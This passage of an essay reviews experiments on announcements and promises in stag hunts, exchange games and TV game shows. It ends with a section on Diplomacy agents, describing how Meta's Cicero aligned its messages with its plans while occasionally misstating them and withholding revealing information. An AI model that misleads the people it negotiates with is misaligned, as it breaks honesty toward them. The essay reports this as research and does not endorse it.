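Yet she knows that Bob got a false belief from her and is about to act on it, and she profits from his mistake. If honesty includes not exploiting false beliefs that one has caused and could easily correct, she has to tell him. Scanlon's principle about losses leads to the same answer, since a warning lowers her payoff by 1 and spares Bob a loss of 7. The principle leaves her free to change her plan, as Jacob was, provided she says so in time. Some philosophers, among them Neil MacCormick, think that even someone who makes a promise only has to prevent harm from the other person's reliance, in which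 case a prompt warning could be enough after a promise too. Alice could avoid the duty to warn by saying at the outset, "That's my plan, but I may change it without telling you."

A duty to warn makes silence informative. Suppose Bob warns Alice in time half the times he drops a sincerely stated plan. If she has heard nothing, she can rely on his plan even if he drops up to two in nine such plans, whereas without warnings the limit is one in eight. If he always warned her in time, his silence would prove that he was still going to the stag, however often he changed his mind.

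Once the hunters are out of earshot, Alice can only keep to her plan or compensate Bob for his loss. If the payoffs are shares of meat and she leaves while he waits, she owes him 7 of her 8 shares. Knowing this, she would stay with the stag whenever she thought the probability that he would stay too was at least 7/15, or about 47 per cent.

In the exchange game, a warning protects Claudia only if Laura changes her mind before the goods are sent, but she is most likely to change it after they arrive.

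## Experiments in which people announce a move in a stag hunt

Aumann's argument implies that hunters who hear "stag" should be no more likely to hunt stag than hunters who hear nothing. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 students in Barcelona. Each played ten rounds with anonymous partners who changed at random. In the main version, one player in each pair completed the words "I intend to play" on a slip of paper with A or B, neutral names for hare and stag. The partner read the slip, and then both chose.

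If both players hunted stag, each earned 90 pesetas, about 60 cents. If both hunted hare, each earned 70. A player who hunted hare while the other hunted stag earned 80. Charness varied only the payoff for hunting stag alone, which changes how sure a player has to be that the other will hunt stag before it makes sense to do the same. When that payoff is 0, the payoffs are ten times those in Artemis and Calliope's hunt.

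| Payoff for stag alone | Confidence needed | "Stag" messages | Sender then hunted stag | Receiver then hunted stag | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2/3 | 112 of 120 | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| 10 | 6/7 | 114 of 120 | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 0 | 7/8 | 89 of 90 | 89% | 96% | 87% |

The results strongly contradicted Aumann's prediction. Over the three games, students sent the message "stag" 315 times, and both players hunted stag after 282 of those messages. When other students played the same games without messages, both hunted stag in 16% of pairings, falling to about 10% in the later rounds.

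In the game with Aumann's own payoffs, though, hunting stag was only slightly better for receivers than hunting hare. Senders who announced "stag" hunted hare in 10 of 89 cases, about one in nine. Stag is the receiver's better choice only if this happens less than one time in eight, so two more such cases among the 89 would have made hare better. At the observed rate, a receiver could expect 79.9 pesetas from hunting stag and 78.9 from hunting hare.

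Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message slip, to test whether students had hunted stag only because they felt bound by what they had written. Of 90 messages, 71 announced cooperation. Only 7 of those 71 senders cooperated, as did 6 of their receivers, and both players cooperated in only one case.

### Choosing first and speaking second

Farrell thought that Aumann was right about speakers who have already chosen. To test this, Charness had 36 students play the game in which a lone stag hunter gets 10, but this time senders recorded their move before filling in a slip that said "I indicate that my play is". Receivers knew that senders had already chosen. Senders again announced "stag" most of the time, in 147 of 180 messages, but only 57% of those announcements were true.

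Because the sender can no longer change the move in this version, a false message has to be a lie. The results therefore give a direct measure of *q*, the chance that a hare hunter claims to be hunting stag. Senders chose hare 95 times and said "stag" in 63 of them, so *q* was about two in three, whereas it would be 1 under Aumann's argument. Even so, the message was of little use to a receiver. Senders hunted stag 47% of the time overall and 57% of the time when they said "stag", but the chance must be at least 86% for hunting stag to be the receiver's better choice in this game.

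These averages combine groups that behaved quite differently. Charness drew each person's partners from a group of six. In one group, all 60 choices that followed a "stag" message were stag, and in another only 3 of 46 were. Two of the six groups hunted stag nearly throughout, two soon switched to hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

People who meet repeatedly affect each other's choices, so the most cautious test counts each group of six as a single observation. In that test, messages sent before the choice did better than no messages (p < 0.0001) and better than messages sent after the choice (p = 0.05), though the second difference is only just significant by the usual standard.

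The same test finds no significant difference between messages sent after the choice and no messages, although both players hunted stag in 38% of pairings with these messages and 16% without. With so few groups, the test could easily miss a real effect. Charness gets a significant result by treating all choices as independent, which they aren't. A compromise is to use only the third round, which gives a p-value of 0.06 for pairs who both hunted stag and 0.19 for individual stag choices. So there is reasonable support for Farrell's view that the order matters, but it remains unclear whether a message sent after the choice has any effect.

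### When both players announce

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got results much closer to Aumann's prediction. Their main experiment involved 160 people at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds on computers with a different partner each time. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ..." at the same time, saw each other's answer and then chose a move.

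Clark and colleagues compared two games in which players earned 1,000 points for hunting stag together and nothing for hunting it alone. In the first game, hunting hare earned 800 whatever the partner did, so a hare hunter had no reason to prefer either move by the partner. In the second, which had the structure of Aumann's game, hunting hare earned 700 if both players did it and 900 if the partner hunted stag.

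Players announced stag about equally often in the two games, 86% and 81% of the time, but kept to it far more often in the first. In that game, both players announced stag in 148 of 200 pairings, and both hunted it in 137 of those. In Aumann's game, both announced stag in 130 pairings, and both hunted it in only 32 of those. After two players agreed on stag in Aumann's game, each one's partner kept to it only about half the time, so deserting was the better choice. Messages raised the share of pairs who both hunted stag from 5.5% to 18.5%, but they also raised the share who hunted different animals from 27% to 47%.

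The two games also differ slightly in risk, since a player needs to be 80% sure that the partner will cooperate in the first and 87.5% sure in the second. This probably isn't the explanation, because players behaved much the same in both games when they couldn't talk, and Charness found no clear effect from larger differences in risk.

Some of the broken announcements were probably sincere. In the first game, three-quarters of the players who announced stag and then hunted hare had just seen their partner announce hare. Even a player who never lies could change plans after seeing that. In Aumann's game, only about a quarter of the players who broke a stag announcement had seen their partner announce hare. The rest had partners who also announced stag, so they may have been lying from the start or may have lost their nerve.

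Clark and colleagues added a third game in which hare paid 900 if both players hunted it and 700 if the partner hunted stag. A player who hunts hare now does better if the partner hunts hare too, so nobody gains by falsely announcing stag. Players mostly did as they had agreed, in 21 of 22 agreements on hare and 18 of 25 on stag. But slightly fewer than half of the announcements were for stag, and play settled on hare, with players using credible messages to secure a safe 900 instead of trying for the 1,000 from stag.

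Charness ran Clark and colleagues' version of Aumann's game with a single sender and written slips. All 120 messages said "stag", and both players hunted stag 101 times. The payoffs therefore don't explain why the results in Manchester and Barcelona differed so much. Farrell's point about timing doesn't explain it either, because everyone in Manchester sent their messages before choosing. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more convincing than a computer message, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other.

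### One speaker or two

In a game where hare always pays 800, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, found that two-way messages led nearly everyone to choose stag, while one-way messages often did not. This is evidence against the explanation that a second speaker makes coordination harder.

*Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) tested both arrangements again with 136 people online, over 15 rounds with changing partners. This time, both players hunted stag much more often when one player announced a move than when both did. The table gives the percentage of pairings in which both players hunted stag. It covers the last 11 of 22 rounds for Cooper and colleagues, the last 5 rounds for Agranov and all rounds for the others.

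| Experiment | No messages | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, hare always pays 800 | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, hare always pays 800 | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's game | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, three games combined | 16% | 86% | – |
| Charness, hare always pays 800 | – | 72% | – |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | 20% | 90% | 51% |

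Having two speakers led to worse results in both experiments, but for different reasons. Agranov's players had trouble agreeing. Only 62% of message pairs agreed on stag, though players seem to have kept about four in five of those agreements. In Clark and colleagues' Manchester experiment, which used Aumann's game, 65% of pairs agreed on stag, but only a quarter of those agreements held because players had trouble believing each other.

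The simpler reason for the weaker result with a single speaker in Cooper and colleagues' game is that more speakers announced hare. When Charness reran the game, speakers announced hare in 20 of 120 messages, compared with 15 of 330 in his own three games. After the 100 announcements of stag, both players hunted stag 86 times. A nervous speaker who gets 800 from hare whatever the partner does has no reason to pretend, so the speaker announces hare and the partner hunts hare too.

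In her survey *Communication in Games*, Agranov concludes that messages from one player are highly effective in stag hunts with equal payoffs, and that results vary more when both players send them. In *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments* (2005), Burton, Loomes and Sefton found that most players announced stag and hunted it if their partner announced it too, but a significant minority misrepresented their intentions. In some of the sessions that included such players, everyone drifted towards announcing one move but playing the safe one, which is Aumann's case, where *q* is 1.

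Talk also does less when the players have unequal reasons to want the stag. In a second game of Agranov's, only one of the two players gained by moving from hare to stag. Both hunted stag in 2% of pairings without messages, 27% with one speaker and 28% with two. The main obstacle was that most speakers didn't propose the stag, including most of those who stood to gain from it. Dishonesty was a smaller problem, since after one-way messages players did what the message indicated at least 80% of the time.

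In all these experiments, the players knew the payoffs and could only name a move. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) covers a looser setting, in which 127 pairs played 40 rounds without knowing the payoffs beforehand. Pairs hunted stag together more often over time, but only if they could communicate. They may have used their messages to work out the game as well as to state intentions, so this experiment does not directly test Aumann's argument.

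### Words compared with a record

A player who doubts a partner's announcement might prefer to know what the partner did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared these two kinds of evidence at the University of Pittsburgh. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced a move. In others, one player learned what the partner had done in the previous round against a different player.

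In their stag hunt, hunting stag together paid 70, hare paid 55 whatever the partner did and stag alone paid 10. A player therefore had to be 75% sure of the partner. Announcements were the better guide:

| Signal | Sender then hunted stag | Receiver then hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| Announced stag | 92% (212 of 231) | 98% (226 of 231) |
| Hunted stag last round | 87% (176 of 202) | 83% (167 of 202) |

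Duffy and Feltovich found that pairs hunted the same animal 84% of the time with announcements, 67% with records and 51% with neither. They ran only three sessions of each kind. The advantage of announcements over no information is statistically significant, but their advantage over records is not.

In the prisoner's dilemma the order was reversed, with the previous move matching the current one 72% of the time and the announcement only 63%. A record of cooperation is hard to fake, because the player had to give up the gain from defecting to get it. This matters less in the stag hunt, at least when the speaker gains nothing from misleading the hearer, as in Duffy and Feltovich's version. Their results therefore don't show how announcements would compare with records in Aumann's game.

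### Groups of nine

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied larger stag hunts, in which nine people each chose an effort from 1 to 7. In the minimum game, each player's payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own effort. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round. If one chose 1, those who chose 7 earned 10 cents. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents.

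In some sessions, all nine players first sent a number from 1 to 7 and saw how many people had sent each number. About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round whether or not they could send messages. Without messages, one low choice was usually enough to start a collapse. By the eighth and last round, a majority chose 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four groups without them.

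A majority is a generous standard, since a single deserter spoils the outcome for everyone. Only one of the eight groups earned the maximum throughout. Of the players who announced 7 in the first round, 86% chose it. If all nine players announce 7 and each independently has an 86% chance of following through, the probability that a given player's eight partners all do so is about 30%. For a player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, that probability must be at least 50% for choosing 7 to be as good on average as choosing 1. With the same payoffs and only one partner, an 86% chance of following through would be enough.

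Messages also did not always prevent coordination failure. In the two unsuccessful groups, many players announced 7 but chose a lower effort, while others announced the safest effort and chose it. The worst-performing group with messages averaged $3.90 over the eight rounds, less than any group without them.

Blume and Ortmann's other game depended on the median effort, so one or two players choosing a lower effort did no harm. In the last round, a majority chose the top effort in seven of the eight groups with messages, compared with two of the eight without. This difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.04), while the difference in the minimum game is not quite significant (p = 0.06).

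In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos had players of the minimum game commit step by step to the moves they announced. These groups came closer to the best outcome than groups that used various kinds of non-binding talk.

### Messages that players chose not to send

Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, had 250 people play Cooper and colleagues' game for 40 rounds with changing partners. Both players could either stay silent or pay to send a message, and the price differed between sessions.

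| Price of a message | Players who sent "stag" | Players who hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| No messages available | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

When sending a message cost 10 or 100, most players sent none and still chose stag. They did so from the first round, so they can't have learned to do it by first sending messages and then finding them unnecessary.

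Blume and colleagues explain this by what a message would have meant. Suppose two players both expect hare, which pays 800. Paying 100 to say "stag" makes sense only for someone who means to hunt stag, because a successful stag hunt would leave the sender with 900, while hare would now leave only 700. The partner should therefore believe the message and hunt stag too. Since either player could change the outcome in this way, the expectation of hare is unstable, and players who see this can choose stag without sending a message. At a price of 300, even a successful message would leave the sender with 700, less than hare pays without a message, so nobody would send it and the reasoning fails, which fits the players' return to hare at that price.

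This resembles the silent agreement in Schlag and Vida's model. It also means cooperation in a stag hunt can depend on players being able to speak, even when hardly any of them do and so there are hardly any statements that could be honest or dishonest.

### Honest or merely sensible

Receivers in Barcelona acted on what they read. If they cared only about money, those who hunted stag in Aumann's game must have been at least 7/8 sure that the sender would too. Charness inferred this belief from their choices rather than asking them about it. Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, found that communication in a prisoner's dilemma made people more optimistic that their partner would cooperate.

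The senders' reasons for keeping to their announcements are much harder to determine. Because "stag" is self-committing, a scrupulous sender and a purely selfish one will both hunt stag if they expect to be believed, so the 282 successful hunts would look the same with either. A sender who wrote "stag" without a plan would also do best to hunt stag afterwards.

It is also unclear why 19 of the 315 senders said "stag" and then hunted hare. Each may have lied, or may have meant it and later changed their mind. Distinguishing the two would require a record of what the sender planned when writing the message, and Charness had only the message and the final choice.

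His reversed version gives better evidence about honesty, because senders had already chosen their move when they announced it. A third of the senders who had chosen hare admitted it. Receivers who read "hare" always hunted hare, while those who were falsely told "stag" hunted stag in 15 of 63 cases. Each successful lie gained the sender 10 pesetas, so a lie was worth about 2.4 pesetas on average. The honest senders therefore gave up very little, which fits a slight dislike of lying but doesn't show how large a gain they would give up to avoid it.

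The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test, because keeping one's word costs something even if the partner believes it. In Charness's version it cost 30 pesetas if the partner cooperated and 60 if the partner defected, and only 10% of those who announced cooperation actually cooperated. In Duffy and Feltovich's version the corresponding costs were lower, at 10 and 30 points, where each point was a 1% chance of winning a dollar. About half (121 of 236) kept their word. The lower cost may account for some of the difference, but the experiments also differed in their participants and in how people sent messages.

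*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2009) combined 45 estimates from games in which each person gains by defecting, and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, a large effect. Announcing cooperation in these games doesn't make it the best reply, so self-interest within a single round can't explain why people cooperate after talking.

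## Experiments on whether people keep promises

Unlike stag hunts, the exchange game can test whether people keep their word when they would gain by breaking it. Once Claudia has delivered the goods, Laura gains by keeping the money.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game of this kind once, for money. The first player, in Claudia's position, could stay out, which gave both players $5. If she went in, the second player, in Laura's position, could either take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. The first player then got $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case she got nothing. Rolling cost the second player $4 and earned the first player $10 on average. Because of the die, a first player who went in and got nothing couldn't tell whether the second player had taken the $14 or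 rolled a 1.

In some sessions, the second player could send the first a free-form message before they played. In others, the first player could send one, or neither could. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid each player $7.

| Payment for staying out | Who could write | First player went in | Second player rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
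| $5 | Second player | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | First player | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Second player | 47% | 49% | 31% |

When second players could send messages, the share of them who rolled rose by more than 20 percentage points in both versions of the game, while messages from the first player made no significant difference.

Of the 48 second players who promised to roll, 38 rolled (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing (33%). First players earned more on average by trusting a promise than by staying out. When staying out paid $5, 75% of promisers rolled, so going in paid $7.50 on average. When staying out paid $7, 83% of promisers rolled, and going in paid an average of $8.33 after a promise but only $1.60 without one. Some of the gap between promisers and other second players must be sorting, since people who already meant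 to roll were probably more willing to say so. But the total number of rollers also rose, which sorting alone would not have caused.

Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent as a promise, which blurs the line between announcing a plan and giving someone the right to hold you to it. They printed every message from one set of sessions, so the two can be counted separately. Of the 24 messages they classed as promises, 5 contained the word "promise" or the phrase "my word", and 3 of those 5 writers rolled. The other 19 messages used plainer wording, such as "I'll choose roll", and 15 of their writers rolled. One player who wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" took the $14 instead of rolling. Five cases are too few to compare solemn words with plain ones, but they give no sign that people who use solemn words are more likely to do what they said.

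The second players might have behaved well because the experimenters were watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment that used a double-blind procedure meant to remove that influence. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

### Guilt at letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion. On this theory, people feel bad about leaving others with less than those others expected, and the larger the disappointment, the worse they feel. Suppose the second player thinks that her partner puts the chance of her rolling at *t*. Her partner then expects $10 × *t* on average, and gets nothing if she doesn't roll. If each dollar of disappointment costs her *g* dollars in guilt, she rolls when

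14 − 10*gt* < 10, or *gt* > 0.4.

If she thinks her partner sees a 40 per cent chance that she will roll, she will roll only if she feels more than a dollar's worth of guilt per dollar of her partner's disappointment. If she thinks her partner puts the chance at 80 per cent, more than 50 cents' worth is enough. A promise can therefore work by raising the partner's expectations, provided the promiser knows it has raised them.

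To test this, the experimenters asked first players what share of second players would roll, and asked second players to guess the average answer of the first players who went in. In the $5 version with messages from the second player, those who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average, and those who didn't roll guessed 45 per cent. The other versions showed the same pattern. It fits guilt aversion, but it would also arise if people who had decided to roll assumed that others would expect them to. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design can't rule out this second explanation.

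The size of the effect is also hard to explain by expectations alone. Second players who promised guessed 63 per cent, and those who didn't guessed 55. In the formula, that difference lowers the guilt needed from about 73 cents per dollar to about 63. This would change the behaviour only of people whose sensitivity to guilt fell between those two amounts, yet promisers rolled more than twice as often as the rest. The guesses probably understate how much a promise changes expectations, because they were about first players in general, not the one who had read the message. Even so, something besides expectations seems to matter, either sorting or a dislike of breaking one's word whatever the other person expects.

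### A ready-made promise

If people simply dislike breaking their word, they should keep a prewritten promise as readily as one they wrote themselves. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, reran the $5 version with 96 new participants. This time the second player chose between a blank sheet and one that read "I promise to choose Roll", rather than writing a message.

The ready-made promise had little effect on cooperation. The first player went in and the second rolled in 29% of pairs, compared with 20% with no messages and 50% when second players used their own words. Only 52% of first players went in, slightly fewer than with no messages. Second players rolled 58% of the time, compared with 44% without messages and 67% with free messages, but with so few pairs, either difference could be due to chance. The ready-made promise may therefore have committed senders nearly as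 strongly as their own words would have, but it did not persuade more first players to trust them.

Guilt aversion is consistent with this result, because a form that anyone could have put in the envelope may not raise the reader's expectations. It would also have been consistent with the opposite result, because the theory doesn't specify which messages people find convincing. The procedures also differed slightly. The new instructions stated that the promise was not binding, whereas in the original sessions the experimenters typically said so only when answering questions.

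Charness's prisoner's dilemma in Barcelona, which also used ready-made wording, is a cruder comparison. Most of the students there who announced cooperation went back on it for 20 or 40 cents, while four in five people who promised in Santa Barbara passed up $4. Fear may explain as much of this difference as wording does, because a student who cooperated in Barcelona could be cheated, while a second player in Santa Barbara who rolled was sure of $10 if her partner had gone in.

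### Switching partners after the promise

A promise normally both commits the speaker and leads the hearer to expect something. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates these two effects. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. In each round, pairs exchanged short messages, and most people promised to roll a die. The computer then picked one member of each pair to choose between taking €14 and rolling the die, with the same payoffs as in Santa Barbara but in euros. The other member had no choice.

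Before the deciders chose, Vanberg gave half of them a new partner. Only the deciders knew about the switch. They could read the new partner's earlier conversation, and nearly all did. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected as much after the switch as before it, and the decider knew this, but someone else had made the promise.

| Decider | Guess at partner's confidence (0 to 1) | Rolled |
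|---|---|---|
| Promised, kept the same partner | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promised, then met a partner who had someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promised, then met a partner with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| Made no promise, kept the same partner | 0.60 | 52% |

Deciders were 19 percentage points less likely to roll for a partner who had received a promise from someone else than for a partner they had made a promise to, even though they thought the two were nearly equally confident. They also knew that a partner with someone else's promise expected more than a partner with no promise, but this barely affected their choices. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their promises for their own sake, and that raised expectations don't explain why.

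Partners were switched at random, so the 19-point difference can't be explained by different kinds of people ending up in each group. The difference also gives an estimate of how strongly a promise binds. About 46% of promisers took the money when they had made no promise to their current partner, and a promise to that partner would have stopped roughly two in five of them.

Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, found another way to separate the effect of making a promise from the effect of the hearer's expectations. Second players wrote free-form messages, but half the time the first player received an empty sheet instead. Second players who had written a promise were more trustworthy than those who hadn't, even when the promise wasn't delivered. Ismayilov and Potters took this as evidence that a promise commits its author regardless of its effect on the hearer. The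 difference could also arise because trustworthy people are more inclined to write promises.

### Changing what the hearer expects

The deciders whom Vanberg switched to new partners had not raised those partners' hopes themselves. A person might feel no guilt about disappointing such hopes but still feel guilty about disappointing hopes she had raised, which are also the kind Scanlon's principles concern. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, tested this by keeping each promiser with the same hearer and varying only how much the hearer could expect.

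In one experiment at UCLA, 280 participants played a trust game in which the decider could give up to $4, in steps of $1, and her partner received three times what she gave. After she had sent her message and her partner had chosen to take part, both learned the chance that she would be able to give anything, which was 5/6 with a reliable device and 1/6 with an unreliable one. The decider then said how much she would give in each case if she could. Her promise was the same in both cases, but her partner could expect much less with the unreliable device.

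Deciders who had promised gave their partners $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. Among those who had sent only chat or no message, the difference was not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer infer that people care about disappointing others' expectations mainly when their own promise supports those expectations. They note that their evidence on non-promisers is weaker because people chose whether to promise.

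Expectations affect giving, but the 60-cent effect is modest. Promisers gave $2.16 more than non-promisers overall, a gap that also includes sorting and any wish to keep one's word for its own sake. With the reliable device, partners who had received a promise expected only about 34% of the full amount on average, while promisers gave 59%.

Each decider answered for both devices, so some may have given different answers because they thought they were supposed to. Ederer and Stremitzer cite another experiment that avoided this and got similar results. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, identify three motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that doesn't depend on what the other person expects.

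Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both factors in one experiment. They used Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome and told them the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. People who had received a promise were more confident when a switch was unlikely, as deciders anticipated, because they expected deciders to care more about their own promises than about a stranger's.

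| Chance of a switch | Decider's guess at partner's confidence | Rolled to keep own promise | Promisers who rolled for a partner with someone else's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 51% | 47% |
| 75% | 0.66 | 58% | 28% |

Deciders with their original partner were no more likely to keep a promise when they thought the partner expected more, which counts against guilt aversion. The results fit Vanberg's explanation better, but only partly. When a switch was likely, deciders rolled far more often if they had made the promise to their partner themselves than if someone else had. When a switch was unlikely, the gap was 4 points and could easily be due to chance. The large gap appeared only in the second half of the experiment. Oddly, expectations seemed to influence promisers who had moved to a new partner, who rolled more often when that partner had more reason for confidence. Some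 of these comparisons rest on only 47 or 72 decisions.

All these experiments fit the view that people keep promises partly because they made them. The results differ on whether people are also more likely to keep a promise when the hearer expects them to. This matters to Claudia because, if Laura kept her word only to avoid disappointing her, Laura could excuse herself from paying by deciding that Claudia had never expected to be paid.

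### Split or steal

Television game shows offer much larger stakes. In the final round of the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talked briefly and then each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Stealing pays more than splitting if the other contestant splits and the same if the other steals, so this is a slightly milder prisoner's dilemma than Susan and Roberto's.

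Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (*Split or Steal?*, 2012) studied 574 of these choices, made between 2007 and 2009. The average jackpot was about £13,400, so a contestant who kept a promise to split gave up about £6,700 if the other contestant also split. Contestants split 53% of the time, and those who had promised to split were much more likely to do so.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, studied a Dutch show with a similar final. The 40% of players who volunteered a promise to cooperate were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who didn't. Promises made at the presenter's request did not predict what players would do.

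In the terms of Aumann's argument, the presenter's question raises *q* towards 1. A player who means to steal can stay quiet if nobody asks, but once asked, silence or a refusal reveals the plan. If nearly everyone then says yes, the answer doesn't distinguish between players. Belot and colleagues suggest that people don't want to volunteer lies, which would explain why an unprompted promise is informative.

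Promises on television weren't randomly assigned, and players who intended to share had every reason to say so, so volunteering a promise may not have made anyone cooperate. The 50 points measure how much a viewer could learn from a volunteered promise. Vanberg's 19 points are a better guide to how much making a promise changes a person's behavior.

In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot and colleagues report that experimental subjects who judged players on the show correctly expected more cooperation from those who volunteered a promise. The same economists' earlier paper, *A Public Dilemma* (2006), reports that the players themselves didn't respond to each other's promises, and van den Assem and colleagues found the same in Britain. The players may have understood that a promise made cooperation more likely but reacted in different ways. A player who cares only about money has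 more to gain from stealing when the other is likely to split, whereas one who likes to repay cooperation has more reason to split. In a group with both kinds of player, these reactions could cancel out.

Contestants who intend to steal can also avoid an outright lie. *Malleable Lies*, another study of a high-stakes show of this kind, starts from the idea that such people prefer statements they can later interpret as true. It therefore sorts statements by whether they are explicit and whether they are unconditional. "I will split" is both. "I'd like us both to go home with something" only implies a choice, and "I'll split if you do" depends on what the other player does. Players who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to cooperate. A player who never lies can use much the same evasions, and a listener does well to notice them in either case.

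The effect of the stakes is less clear. On *Golden Balls*, cooperation fell as the jackpot grew towards the median of £4,300, then levelled off at around 45%. On the American show *Friend or Foe*, almost half the contestants cooperated, and *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) found that the rate didn't change between stakes of $200 and more than $10,000. These figures include players who promised nothing, so they don't show whether people break more promises when more money is at stake. The contestants were also on national television, and some may have kept their word to avoid looking greedy in front of people they knew, a penalty the students in the laboratory didn't face.

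### How far Claudia could rely on a promise

In the original exchange game, it makes sense for Claudia to deliver the goods if she is at least 2/3 sure that Laura will pay. Promisers kept their word 79% of the time in Santa Barbara, 73% in Jena and 51 to 58% in Rome, so only the Santa Barbara and Jena rates would be high enough.

Much of this reliability comes from people who would have paid anyway. The random switches make it possible to estimate what share of the others pay because they promised. The estimated share is about two in five in Jena, and also in Rome when a switch was likely, but only about one in thirteen in Rome when a switch was unlikely. If the share is two in five, Claudia can rely on a promise only if at least 44% of people in Laura's position would have paid without promising. If it is one in thirteen, that figure rises to 64%, barely below the 67% she would need if Laura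 said nothing.

These estimates come from promises that people made in their own words and that cost only a few euros to keep. Claudia would probably have less reason to trust a promise made on a printed form or in answer to a presenter's question. None of these experiments raised only the cost of keeping a promise, so they don't show how much she could safely deliver in reliance on one.

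## Diplomacy agents built to speak honestly or to keep contracts

Programmers can build players that always mean what they say but are entirely free to change their plans afterwards, whereas experimenters can't recruit people like that. In 2022, two teams built agents for the board game Diplomacy that help to separate sincerity from promise-keeping. Meta's agent, Cicero, wrote messages to fit the moves it was planning at the time, but could change its plans later. DeepMind's agents agreed on contracts about their moves, and the researchers varied whether the agents kept them.

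In Diplomacy, seven players command the powers of Europe just before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can't dislodge an equally strong defender alone, but other units can support its attack, including another player's units. Players therefore need help from their rivals, but the rules don't enforce agreements.

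### How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent whose two main parts are a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. An "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, connects the two parts.

The language model first had to learn to write messages that fit a given intent. Meta had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people, but no record of what the writers were planning. Their later moves were an unreliable guide, because some writers had lied and others had changed their plans after further messages.

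The team dealt with these two problems separately (Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). They trained a second model to predict players' moves from their conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns in which the player was most likely to have lied. To find these turns, they estimated how likely someone was to complain afterwards with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". To deal with changes of plan, they gave this model each conversation only up to the message they were labelling, and added lines in which both players confirmed their orders. They used the model's prediction as the writer's plan at that moment. On a small test set, the predictions matched what the messages said 97% of the time.

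The planner predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and picks the best move for Cicero against those predictions. It settles on a single move so that Cicero doesn't talk about one option and play another. It also considers the moves that the recipient of Cicero's message might plausibly make and picks the one that would help Cicero most. The language model then writes a message that fits both moves. Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

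Two expert players on the Cicero team judged unfiltered messages in 126 positions. They found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan when the language model was given that plan, compared with 83% when it was given the position but not the plan.

A filter then discarded messages that seemed to contradict the plan. The team tested it on 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 and also discarded 24% of the others. That left 7 contradictions among the roughly 760 messages that passed, so Cicero might still have misstated its plan in just under 1% of its messages.

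Another filter was meant to block honest messages that gave too much away, such as one telling a neighbour which of its territories Cicero was about to attack. About 15% of the time, when the choice of message seemed to matter most, Cicero estimated how the other player would react to each of eight candidate messages and discarded the three worst for its planned move. Cicero was therefore close to a player that never lies.

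However, the planner worked out Cicero's moves only for the current turn. For later turns, Cicero relied on a model that imitated human players. If Cicero told an ally that it would attack Turkey next year, it was describing what a human player might do, because the planner had made no such plan.

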